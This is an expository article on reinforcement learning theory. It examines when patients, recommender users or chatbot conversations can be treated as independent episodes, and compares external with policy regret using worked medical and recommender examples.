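# Whether patients, users or conversations can serve as independent episodes for deployed learning systems

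## Episodes, resets and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns by trial and error. It chooses actions, observes the results, and adjusts its later choices to increase a numerical score called the reward. Such programs play board games, steer robots, choose what websites recommend and shape chatbots' answers. Much of the mathematical theory assumes that the learner gets many separate attempts at the same task. Each attempt, called an episode, has a fixed beginning and end, after which the environment restarts. A game of chess fits this definition because the pieces return to their starting squares before the next game. Papers in the field also apply the idea to medicine and online services, where the unit treated as an episode is a patient, a user, a session or a conversation. Whether the theory's guarantees hold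 in a hospital or on a website depends on whether these units restart as a chess game does.

### One patient as a decision process

In *Reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides from an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Johansson (2019) follows a patient with sepsis, a complication of infection that can lead to organ failure and death. The patient has trouble breathing, so the first decision is whether to start mechanical ventilation. Ventilation is uncomfortable, so the next decision is whether to sedate the patient. Sedation may lower the patient's blood pressure, and the decision is then whether to raise it with drugs.

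The state describes the patient at the moment of a decision. For ventilation, Johansson includes demographics, physiological measurements, ventilator settings, level of consciousness and the current dose of sedatives. The actions are what the clinician can do, such as inserting or removing the breathing tube or changing a dose. The rewards are numbers that score how the patient fares. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible state.

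A decision problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. If a drug that failed last week changes how the patient will respond today, the state must include last week's drug.

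### The episodic protocol

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the usual protocol, which has $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. In the sepsis example, each patient involves three decisions, so $H$ is 3 and $K$ is the number of patients. Episode $k$ runs as follows.

1. The learner settles on a policy $\pi_k$, using whatever it observed in earlier episodes.
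2. The environment draws a starting state $s_1$ from a fixed probability distribution $d_1$.
3. At each step $h$ from 1 to $H$, the policy picks an action $a_h$, the learner receives a reward $r_h$, and the environment draws the next state from a distribution that depends on $s_h$ and $a_h$.
4. The episode ends, the learner keeps the record, and the environment draws a fresh starting state from $d_1$.

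The last step is the reset, which returns the environment to a starting condition that does not depend on earlier actions, so only the learner's knowledge carries over from one episode to the next. This is a strong assumption, and it is easy to miss in the notation because it appears only as the absence of an index $k$ on $d_1$ and on the rules for rewards and next states. It means that patient 9,000 comes from the same distribution as patient 1 and responds to treatment by the same rules, whatever the learner did to the 8,998 people in between.

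Treating episodes as independent involves two assumptions, and textbooks tend to mention one or the other. In Sutton and Barto's chapter, the next episode starts independently of how the last one ended. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (Zhao, 2020), a master's thesis from McGill University, assumes that one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next, meaning how the environment responds to actions.

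The first of these can be relaxed. Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026) start every episode from the same fixed state in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*, but add that a random start would work as well. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) goes further and lets an adversary, an imagined opponent of the learner, pick each episode's starting state. So an influx of sicker patients in winter does not by itself invalidate the theory, provided one accepts that the learner and the ideal policy it is compared with are both scored from each patient's condition on arrival.

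### Regret

The value of a policy, $V^{\pi}(s_1)$, is the total reward that it collects on average over one episode that starts in state $s_1$. Write $V^{*}(s_1)$ for the value of the best possible policy. The regret after $K$ episodes is then

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V^{*}(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right],$$

where $s_1^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$. In the hospital: for each patient, take the outcome to expect under the best policy for someone arriving in that condition, subtract the outcome to expect under the policy the learner used, and add up the differences. Both terms are expectations, so plain bad luck does not count. A patient whom the best policy could not have saved adds nothing to the regret by dying.

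Theorists look for sublinear bounds on regret, which grow more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If each patient is an episode and the bound is $\sqrt{K}$ in suitable units, total regret over 10,000 patients is at most 100, or 0.01 per patient. Over a million patients it is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per patient.

"Suitable units" covers a good deal. For problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of

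$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on the square root across all problems of this kind. Take a toy hospital with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and ignore constants and logarithms. After 10,000 patients the bound still allows an average shortfall of about 1.4 out of a possible 10. Getting the average down to a hundredth of the maximum takes about two million patients. Ten states is also a very crude description of a sick person.

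### The cap on a single loss

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode of $H$ steps yields a total between 0 and $H$, so it can add at most $H$ to the regret. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, set the largest possible gap to $H$. The second term in the bound of Zhang and colleagues, $HK$, is this cap summed over $K$ episodes. Foster and Rakhlin rescale the rewards so that an episode yields at most 1, which makes the cap 1.

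A death therefore counts as one bounded loss. In Foster and Rakhlin's units, a total regret of 100 over 10,000 patients could mean that the learner's choices killed 100 people who would have done perfectly under the best policy, if the other 9,900 were treated as well as possible. Dann and colleagues point out that a regret bound gives no useful assurance about any individual episode, because it does not show in which episodes the gap from the best policy is small.

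A designer can make the penalty for death a thousand times larger than any other, but it is still a fixed penalty applied once. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer has to scale the rewards down to fit and then scale the bound up by the same factor.

The cap is less callous than it sounds, because anyone who compares treatments across a population gives a death some finite weight, and a learner that never tries an uncertain drug can't discover that it is the better one. Together, the cap and the reset let the learner experiment, since the worst outcome stays inside one episode while what it learns carries over to all the later ones.

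### Without resets

Some interactions never break into episodes, such as Sutton and Barto's example of an ongoing process-control task. In this continuing setting, the learner has one long run of $T$ steps, with no reset to undo the effects of its early actions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the danger with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't know in advance which is which. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the run lasts 100,000 steps. A learner that guesses loses 50,000 in reward on average and can't recover any of it later, however skilled it becomes. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$, so the average loss per step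 never falls.

If the same run is split into 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, with a reset after each, the learner guesses wrong at most once, loses at most 10, and chooses correctly from then on. The two actions are the same as before, so the resets alone make the hopeless problem trivial.

In some continuing problems, the learner can always get from any state to any other, so a mistake loses reward but can be repaired. Plaut and colleagues find that nearly all of learning theory assumes every error is recoverable, and they list this condition and periodic resets among the forms that assumption takes. A less visible form compares the learner only with what was still possible from the state it had reached. By that measure, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally good.

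A hospital can be described as a series of patients, each of whom arrives, receives treatment and leaves, or as a single place that runs for decades with the same staff, wards and bacteria. Anyone who calls each patient an "episode" is choosing the first description, because the mathematics does not determine which one applies.

### Patients, users and conversations as episodes

Theorists often make that choice, usually in a sentence motivating their work. Dann and colleagues give the example of a drug treatment task "where each patient is one episode". Patients can differ in background information that affects both the rewards and the responses to treatment, and the algorithms work even if an adversary chooses that information. But the rule linking background to outcome must be the same for every patient.

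In *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), "the users take the role of the environments". Each round of the protocol serves two people, who may be customers, users or patients. One comes from a group willing to bear the risk of experiments, such as paid volunteers, and the other from a more cautious group. The algorithm learns only from the first group's data. When the best action beats the rest by a clear margin, the cautious group's total regret stays below a constant, however many episodes there are. Huang and colleagues assume for convenience that both groups respond identically, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

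Johansson's slides treat patients as independent in two settings. Where each patient needs a single decision, the slides describe each state as an "i.i.d. patient", meaning an independent draw from the same distribution. Where treatment takes several steps, patients 1, 2 and 3 each have their own sequence of actions and rewards, and averaging their total rewards estimates the policy's value. Another patient, Anna, appears in May and again in September, and her health in September depends on her treatment in May. The episodic model allows this dependence if both visits belong to one episode, but if each visit is its own episode, the model's reset assumption is violated.

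The convention of treating each episode as a different person is most explicit in work on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes what others can observe. A privacy definition has to specify which data belongs to whom, and this convention is a simple way to do that. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020) sets up a protocol between a learner and a sequence of distinct users, with personalised medical treatment as a motivating case. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes tying each episode to a specific user as common in personalised services. In a footnote, it acknowledges that users may return, assumes for simplicity that they do not, and suggests grouping a returning user's visits together. Grouping fixes the privacy accounting but does not address what the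 user remembers from the last visit, which is what matters for regret.

Recent papers in this line of work keep the convention but update the examples. Lu and colleagues describe a clinician who recommends a medication, observes its effects and adjusts the recommendation. In *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, He and Zhou (2026) assign a unique user to each episode and give the example of a multi-step exchange between a user and a large language model.

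Applied work takes its episode boundaries from the service itself. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), an episode is a customer's conversation with an automated agent. The state at each turn is the whole exchange so far, and the episode can end when the customer has no further messages or the conversation is successfully resolved. In *RecoMind* (2025), a recommender system, an episode is a session, which ends when the user leaves the platform. The first state of a session contains the items the system most recently recommended to that user and the user's reactions to them. Including these items is sensible because they help predict what the user wants next, but it also makes the starting state depend on earlier actions, which a reset rules out.

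Some theorists acknowledge the problem in their own models. In *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), Yi He has each user generate one episode, always from the same starting state, and notes that the learner's releases may influence the preferences of later users. The model therefore lets the rewards in each episode depend on the learner's earlier releases, but keeps the starting state and the response to actions fixed. Regret grows at most like $K^{3/4}$, where $K$ is the number of users, which at 10,000 users would allow an average shortfall of 0.1 in the units used above. Yi He makes clear that this is external regret, which scores the alternative policy on the preferences that users had after the learner's own releases. Policy regret would score it on the preferences that the alternative would have produced.

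## What a unit must satisfy to count as an independent episode

A patient, user or conversation must meet five conditions for the episodic protocol and the regret formula to describe it correctly. Below, $\mathbf{a}$ is the whole sequence of actions the learner took before unit $k$, and $\mathbf{a}'$ is any other sequence it could have taken.

1. The next unit's starting state does not depend on earlier actions. If $d_k(\mathbf{a})$ is the distribution of starting states for unit $k$ after the actions $\mathbf{a}$, then $d_k(\mathbf{a}) = d_k(\mathbf{a}')$. As a plain test: if every earlier patient had received the other drug, would this one have arrived in the same condition?
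2. The next unit's dynamics and rewards do not depend on earlier actions either. With $P_k$ for the rule that produces the next state and $R_k$ for the rule that produces the reward, $P_k(\mathbf{a}) = P_k(\mathbf{a}')$ and $R_k(\mathbf{a}) = R_k(\mathbf{a}')$. Would the same treatment have worked equally well on this patient, whatever the earlier patients received?
3. All harm done in a unit appears in that unit's recorded reward. If $L_k$ is all the loss that the actions in unit $k$ cause, to anyone and at any time, and $\ell_k$ is the loss on record for the unit, then $L_k = \ell_k$. Could someone who read only this patient's chart, up to discharge, find all the damage?
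4. The number of units to come does not depend on earlier outcomes. If $K$ is the total number of units, the probability that $K$ exceeds $k$ is the same whatever happened in units 1 to $k$. If the last ten patients had died, would the next one still come?
5. The learner knows the outcome of a unit before the next one begins, or its guarantee accounts for the delay. If the outcome of unit $k$ arrives at the end of unit $k + \delta_k$, then either $\delta_k = 0$ or the regret bound has a term for the delays. How many new patients has the clinic started by the time it learns how the last one fared?

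Conditions 1 and 2 are the reset. The other three concern the bookkeeping, and they can fail even when the reset is perfect.

### Dependence that breaks the reset, and dependence that doesn't

"Independent" in conditions 1 and 2 does not require patients' outcomes to be statistically independent. Suppose patients 50 and 51 are in the same ward in January. Both may do badly because influenza is going round, so the outcome of one helps to predict the outcome of the other. The learner did nothing to cause this dependence, so both conditions still hold.

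Suppose that patient 50 receives drug A and dies, so the learner gives drug B to patient 51. Patient 51's outcome depends statistically on patient 50's, but patient 51 would have responded to drug B in the same way if patient 50 had lived. The theory allows this dependence, which is necessary for learning.

The reset rules out carryover, where the treatment of patient 50 itself changes patient 51's condition or response. This can happen, for example, when resistant bacteria pass from one patient to the other.

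Formal definitions separate these cases by holding the learner fixed. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, consider a trained agent that no longer changes. They write the joint probability of all its rewards as a product with one factor per episode, and rewards within an episode may depend on each other in any way. For a learner that does change, *Stochastic Descent Analysis of Representation Learning Algorithms* (2014) requires that episodes be independent and identically distributed for each fixed setting of the learner's parameters, and that they not overlap in time. Clinics and websites constantly violate the no-overlap requirement.

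The dependence that the learner creates does not harm regret bounds, but it complicates later analysis of the data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey by Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), points out that data from separately sampled people would be independent if the designers had fixed all the policies in advance. Once the algorithm pools everyone's data to choose each person's treatment, the usual statistical methods, which assume independent people, are generally invalid.

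Theorists have to work around this dependence too. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the current policy visits each state. Past episodes are a poor guide because the learner computed the policy from them, so the algorithm waits and evaluates the policy on later episodes, keeping only those consistent with that policy. The method is sound because later episodes follow the same transition rules whatever the learner did in the meantime. This is where the proof relies on condition 2. If treating the first thousand patients changed how the next thousand respond, the later episodes would follow different transition rules.

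### The stable unit treatment value assumption

Conditions 1 and 2 closely resemble an assumption that statisticians who study cause and effect have long used. In *Causality*, the opening chapter of a textbook, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin define it as the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. A unit's potential outcomes are the results it would have under each possible treatment, including those it never receives. SUTVA assumes that the treatments given to other units do not change these outcomes ("no interference") and that each treatment comes in only one version. The idea is older than the name. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* credits the definition to David Cox in 1958 and the summary of it to Rubin.

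The chapter's running example is two people with headaches. Whether you take an aspirin should not affect my headache, unless we share a room and your complaining prolongs mine. Farm researchers leave unfertilised strips between their plots to keep the treatment of one plot from affecting another. In some early AIDS drug trials, patients shared their pills with other patients so that nobody would receive only a placebo. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* describes a cured patient who frees up hospital resources, which benefits an untreated patient in the next room.

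SUTVA differs from the reset conditions in three ways that matter for a learning system.

One difference is that SUTVA covers every other unit, including those treated at the same time, while conditions 1 and 2 cover only earlier ones. The episodic protocol runs one episode at a time, so it cannot represent interference between two patients in adjacent beds.

SUTVA also takes the list of units as given. Suppose a clinic's algorithm treats people with mild cases so brusquely that they stop coming. If each remaining patient responds to each drug as before, SUTVA still holds. But condition 1 fails, because the typical new arrival is now sicker as a result of the algorithm driving milder cases away.

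SUTVA requires each unit's actual outcome under each treatment to be fixed, whereas the reset conditions require only that the outcome probabilities be fixed, since two patients in the same state may fare differently by chance. Philip Dawid's weaker assumption, which the University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions* calls the stable unit treatment *distribution* assumption, is closer to what reinforcement learning needs.

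To test for interference, Imbens and Rubin imagine putting people into rooms in pairs, giving one member of some pairs an aspirin, and observing the other member's headache. This test works only if what happens in one room doesn't affect the others, so it still assumes no interference between rooms. They conclude that the assumption has to rest on knowledge of the subject. A doctor can judge whether condition 2 is plausible by knowing how a disease spreads, but not from the reward log alone.

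Whether it is reasonable to assume no interference between units also depends on scale. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on clinical trials, describes the assumption as doubtful for infectious diseases but defensible when the trial enrols a small fraction of the people at risk. Unlike a trial, which can stay small, a successful deployed system ends up treating most of the population, so an assumption that was reasonable in the pilot may fail at launch.

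The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) endorses Spiegelman's view that SUTVA is mostly unnecessary because researchers can now model spillovers directly. It adds that untangling spillovers is an "ill-posed inverse problem", meaning that many patterns of spillover fit the same data and researchers need prior assumptions to choose among them. The argument is reasonable for estimating treatment effects, but modeling spillovers helps less with a regret bound, whose proof assumes the reset. A designer can add the spillover to the state, but that state then persists from one patient to the next, so patients are no longer independent episodes.

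### Passive drift and active non-stationarity

Conditions 1 and 2 allow the world to change, provided the learner does not cause the change. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call changes from outside causes passive and changes that result from the system's own past interactions active. Health care has both kinds. Hospitals' equipment and staffing change over the decades, which is passive change, and public health evolves in response to the treatments that were available earlier, which is active change.

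Their model is a sequence of decision problems $M_1, M_2, \ldots$, one per episode, each with its own starting distribution, dynamics and rewards. If $H_i$ is everything that happened in episode $i$, the next problem follows the rule

$$\mathcal{T}(m, h, m') = \Pr(M_{i+1} = m' \mid M_i = m,\; H_i = h).$$

If this probability depends on $h$, the non-stationarity is active rather than purely passive, and condition 1 or condition 2 fails.

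Chandak and colleagues illustrate the danger with a toy robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and reduces the next day's reward for both. Suppose, for example, that each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1%. A robot that always runs has a higher total reward than one that always walks for about 47 days, but after a year it has earned about 975, against 2,920 for the walker. Even on the last day of that year, the worn-out robot earns more by running (0.26) than by walking (0.21). An algorithm that treats the decline as passive drift will therefore choose running every day and make the damage worse.

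Passive drift is much easier to handle in theory. Kulkarni and colleagues let an adversary pick a different loss function for every episode, as long as it picks them all before the learner starts. The regret bound therefore holds however the rewards drift, provided they don't react to the learner. But regret is measured against the single policy that would have done best over the whole run, not the best policy at each moment, and the transition rules have to stay fixed.

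Active and passive decline can look identical under a single unchanging policy, and Chandak and colleagues note that their method makes no effective distinction between them in that case. The distinction isn't needed to predict how the same policy will do next. Greenberg and Mannor's test compares a fixed agent's recent rewards with a reference set of past episodes and raises an alarm when they deteriorate, but the alarm does not identify the cause. The test may also miss severe carryover. If a policy filled a ward with resistant bacteria years ago and has kept it that way since, outcomes will be steady but worse than they need to be, and only a change of policy, there or elsewhere, would reveal this.

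### A chain of linked episodes is one long episode

If each episode changes the next, the boundaries between them are mathematically arbitrary. Chandak and colleagues observe that one could treat the whole chain $H_1, H_2, \ldots, H_n$ as a single episode in a "mega" decision problem, whose hidden state includes whatever carries over from one episode to the next. This reduces the number of episodes from $n$ to 1 without changing anything about the world.

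A guarantee about the average loss per episode fails when there is only one episode, because there is nothing to average over. Chandak and colleagues give the example of health care, where there is one long history of public health and nobody can go back in time to sample another.

Methods for continuing problems, which have no resets, are an alternative, but they generally assume that the learner can always get back to every state. That assumption fails when the state includes the date, because past dates never recur. Real episodes provide this kind of return automatically, since each reset brings the process back to the same starting point. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that any task with finite episodes therefore settles into a unique long-run pattern under any policy, which work on continuing problems often assumes without proof.

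Chandak and colleagues keep the division into episodes but accept that the episodes are linked. They assume that the way one episode changes the next stays fixed over time, so one history of $n$ linked episodes yields roughly $n$ examples of that change. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and their example of how it fails leads to condition 3.

### Hidden harm, lost units and late outcomes

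For example, an industrial motor can degrade with use while its performance stays normal until it breaks. Every unit of work contributes to the damage, but only the last has a recorded failure. A regret calculation therefore assigns the whole loss to that unit, or to none if the log ends before the motor breaks.

Medical records have the same gap. Gazi and colleagues mention cases where the real goal is a person's cardiovascular health after six months, but the algorithm must choose actions daily. Designers then often substitute an earlier measurement that they expect to predict the later one. Condition 3 holds to the extent that the substitute captures the harm. It also fails when the harm falls on someone who never becomes a unit, such as a patient's family, or exceeds the largest loss the reward scale can register.

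When condition 4 fails, a bad learner can look good. Gazi and colleagues warn that a badly delivered digital intervention can lead people to disengage completely, for instance by removing the app. Suppose that each visit to a service is an episode worth at most 1, and that a satisfied user would make 1,000 visits. One learner annoys the user, who leaves for good after 10 visits, so its regret can't exceed 10. Another learner keeps the user for all 1,000 visits but falls short by 0.05 each time, for a regret of 50. The learner that lost the user has a regret at least five times lower.

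Leaving in the middle of a visit is a milder problem, because it affects only the length of that episode and doesn't cancel later ones. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) notes that theorists usually fix the length of an episode, as when a platform interacts with a user for a set number of rounds. The paper instead handles lengths drawn from a probability distribution.

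Condition 5 is the easiest to repair on paper. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinic that learns how a treatment worked only when the patient comes back for a scheduled appointment. They assume that the delays are random, independent of one another and finite on average. For a broad class of algorithms, the delay then adds a term to the regret that is proportional to

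$$H S A \; \mathbb{E}[\tau],$$

where $H$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of steps, states and actions and $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is the average delay. The term does not grow with the number of patients, so its share per patient shrinks to nothing in the end.

Delay can matter for a long time because the formula counts it in episodes, not days. A clinic that starts 20 patients a day and learns each outcome 25 days later is always waiting for about 500 outcomes. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the extra term is then about 100,000, before including a factor that depends on the algorithm. That is the largest regret 10,000 patients could produce, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 10,000 patients. An actual algorithm might do much better than its bound.

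Delays add more regret when rewards can also drift. Kulkarni and colleagues report that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an added regret of about $H\sqrt{\mathfrak{D}}$, where $\mathfrak{D}$ is the sum of all the delays. At the same clinic, that comes to about 2.2 out of a possible 10 per patient over 10,000 patients. The total added regret keeps growing as patients arrive, but more slowly than the number of patients.

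### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Whether health care or a recommender meets each condition depends on what is counted as one unit. Imbens and Rubin treat the same person at a different time as a different unit, and call it a "fundamental mistake" to think otherwise. In the comments on the Spiegelman post, its author disagrees, arguing that generalising from a person today to the same person tomorrow takes assumptions, but so does generalising from one person to another. This dispute matters less than it seems for a learning system, because under either view two visits by one user can count as two units, and the first may still change the second.

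Suppose a video service has a million visits from 20,000 users in 8,000 households. Treating each visit as an episode gives plenty of data, but a user who saw something upsetting yesterday arrives today in a different state. Treating each user as an episode puts that memory inside the episode, where the model can handle it, but what one user watches may still influence others in the same home. Treating each household as an episode includes that influence, but people in different households talk to each other and see the same popular videos. Only the whole platform contains all of these effects, and using it as the unit leaves a single episode.

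Hospital data can similarly be divided into smaller or larger units. The freed bed in the *Ten Rules* example is interference between episodes if the unit is the patient, but an ordinary event within an episode if the unit is the hospital. Using hospitals as units leaves far fewer episodes, however, and each lasts for decades.

Treating a larger unit as the episode raises the regret bound of Zhang and colleagues, which is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, ignoring logarithms, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of length $H$. With 50 visits per user, switching from visits to users makes the episodes 50 times longer and 50 times fewer, so $H^3K$ grows by a factor of 2,500 and the bound by a factor of 50. The full increase is larger because the state must now also describe what the user remembers, which raises $S$.

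Jamshidi, Shahverdikondori and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, offer a more principled way to find the boundary, at least for units treated at the same time. They draw a graph with a line between any two people whose treatments affect each other. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece is a separate problem. Within a piece, the number of joint treatments grows exponentially with the number of people, so 20 people with two options each have over a million combinations. But if each person is affected by only three others, only 16 combinations matter to any one person. On a service where chains of contacts connect nearly everyone, the graph is essentially one piece. Their model assumes that a round's rewards depend only on that round's treatments, so it covers interference but not carryover.

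Sometimes the boundary is fairly natural. *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) designs an algorithm for ADAPTS HCT, a trial in which each patient takes part with a care partner. The two plainly affect each other, and one of the algorithm's actions is a weekly message encouraging them to play a game together, so the paper treats each pair as one episode. It gives the fact that pairs join the trial separately as a reason to think that nothing spills over from one pair to the next. It calls the episodic model an "approximation".

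The table below applies the five conditions to the three units that papers name most often. By common convention, a returning patient or user counts as a new unit. The entries are rough judgements about typical deployments, and a particular hospital or service could differ.

| Condition | Patients | Recommender users | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting state unaffected by earlier actions | Sometimes met: new patients arrive unaffected, returning ones don't | Usually broken: returning users bring tastes that earlier visits shaped | Sometimes met: a blank chat starts afresh, one with stored memory doesn't |
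| 2. Dynamics and rewards unaffected by earlier actions | Sometimes met: most drugs work the same on the next patient, but infections spread | Usually broken: users tire of what they have already seen | Sometimes met: a new user responds afresh, a disappointed one may not |
| 3. All harm in the recorded reward | Sometimes met: charts show deaths, but often miss late effects and harm to others | Usually broken: clicks don't show lasting effects | Usually broken: a rating doesn't show what came of the advice |
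| 4. Number of units unaffected by outcomes | Usually met: illness brings patients in regardless | Usually broken: bored or annoyed users stop coming | Usually broken: people give up on a chatbot that fails them |
| 5. Outcome known in time, or delay accounted for | Sometimes met: some results take hours, others months | Usually met: clicks arrive at once, though purchases can lag | Sometimes met: ratings come quickly, consequences late or never |

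## What a regret bound measures when one unit affects the next

A regret bound can remain true when the treatment of one patient changes how later patients respond, but what it measures depends on how it scores the treatment that the learner did not use. External regret scores that treatment on the history the learner produced, while policy regret scores it on the history the treatment itself would have produced. Suppose a hospital gave drug B to its first 999 patients, which left patient 1,000 harder to treat with any drug. Under external regret, the hospital's loss from not using drug A depends on how well A would have worked on patient 1,000 after 999 patients on B. Under policy regret, it depends on how well A would have worked if the first 999 patients had received A too.

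### The two formulas

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a formula for each. The learner acts over $T$ rounds, one per unit, and an action can be a single drug or a whole policy for one patient. Each round produces a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (the worst possible). The loss on round $t$ is $f_t(h, x)$, where $x$ is the action on that round and $h$ is the list of all earlier actions, so the loss can depend on how the learner treated earlier patients. The learner's action on round $t$ is $X_t$, and $X_{<t}$ stands for its actions before that round. In the same way, $y_t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the actions in the comparison, a sequence $y$ that comes from a set $\mathcal{C}$. Usually that set contains only constant sequences, such as "drug A for everyone". External regret is

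$$\max_{y\in\mathcal{C}}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, f_t(X_{<t},\, X_t) - f_t(X_{<t},\, y_t) \,\bigr],$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_{y\in\mathcal{C}}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, f_t(X_{<t},\, X_t) - f_t(y_{<t},\, y_t) \,\bigr].$$

The two formulas differ only in the history that comes before $y_t$. If earlier actions don't affect later losses, that history makes no difference and the formulas are equal, so there is no need to distinguish them in the theory of independent episodes. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of an investor whose trades are too small to move the stock market.

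With carryover, external regret compares the learner with something nobody could have done. Suppose the learner gave everyone drug B and is compared with giving everyone drug A. For patient 500, the formula uses the outcome under A. For patient 501, it uses the outcome under A after 500 patients on B. So patient 500 is treated as receiving A when the formula counts their own outcome, but B when it counts the outcomes of later patients. Arora and colleagues say this "is not a feasible situation".

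A learner can also achieve low external regret by making the alternatives perform badly. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which every choice leads to the maximum loss, and then repeats that action forever. The algorithm then incurs the maximum loss in every round, but so would every alternative on the same history, so its external regret stops growing.

The regret formula for episodes has the same weakness, because it takes each patient's condition on arrival as given. A theorem that allows an adversary to choose the starting states may well still hold when the learner's own actions make new arrivals sicker, but the regret it bounds doesn't include the harm from that extra sickness.

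Several papers prove bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ against an "adaptive adversary", meaning an environment that reacts to what the learner has done. These are bounds on external regret, so they do not cover carryover, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that readers can easily misunderstand them.

### When the first action decides everything

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment that reacts to it. Arora and colleagues prove this using an action $y$ that the learner has some probability $p$ of choosing on round 1. The loss on round 1 is 0 for every action. From round 2 onwards, the loss is 1 on every round if the first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the learner does later.

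The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, or roughly $pT$. With $p = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$, that is about 100 lost units. Any constant sequence other than $y$ would have lost nothing, so the whole amount is policy regret. External regret is zero because, after the first action, all actions have the same loss on every later round, and no alternative could have done better on the learner's own history.

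The expected loss of 100 averages two very different outcomes. The learner loses nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and loses all 9,999 later units in the other. The probability could also be much higher than 0.01, because whoever constructs the environment can make $y$ the learner's most likely first action. With only two actions, $p$ is then at least one half, and the expected loss is at least about 5,000 out of 10,000.

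*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for systems built on language models. In its running example, a coding agent works through a series of tasks in one persistent workspace. Before each task, a selector chooses the agent's configuration (a prompt and a set of model parameters), and each configuration inherits the code left by earlier ones. For any selector, there is an environment with two configurations in which expected policy regret over $T$ tasks is at least $(T-1)/2$. The paper also constructs a run in which external regret is zero and policy regret is $T-1$, the largest possible value if the first task incurs no loss.

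Better learning doesn't help, because the damage happens before the learner has any data. This is essentially the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues. A learner that could ask for help before acting could avoid the damage, but the theorem doesn't allow for that. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that no guarantee can cover every environment, and there are few hospitals where the first prescription determines what happens to every later patient.

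### Two treatments and 10,000 patients

External regret can also mislead when each action does very little harm. In a constructed example, treatment A succeeds with probability 0.70 and treatment B with probability 0.75. But each use of B lowers every later patient's chance of success under either treatment by 0.00002, or one extra failure per 50,000 later patients. An antibiotic that breeds resistance to itself and to related drugs might behave roughly like this.

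If all 10,000 patients receive A, about 7,000 treatments succeed. If they all receive B, patient $t$ comes after $t-1$ uses of B, and the expected number of successes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10{,}000}\left[0.75 - 0.00002\,(t-1)\right] \approx 7{,}500 - 1{,}000 = 6{,}500.$$

By the last patient, B works with probability 0.55, below A's 0.70 at the start. Always-B therefore has a policy regret of about 500.

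Always-B has zero external regret because A has declined as much as B, so B is still 0.05 better for each patient who arrives. On the history that always-B produced, A would have had only about 6,000 successes.

Always-A gets the opposite scores. Nobody has used B, so B would have succeeded 7,500 times on that history. Always-A therefore has an external regret of 500, even though it cures 500 more people than always-B. The table also includes the best possible plan, which gives B to only the last 2,500 patients.

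| Plan | Successes | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 6,500 | 0 | 500 |
| A for everyone | 7,000 | 500 | 0 |
| A for 7,500 patients, then B for 2,500 | 7,062 | 375 | −62 |

External regret ranks the worst plan first. Always-B corresponds to a performatively stable model, which looks best on the data its own deployment produced.

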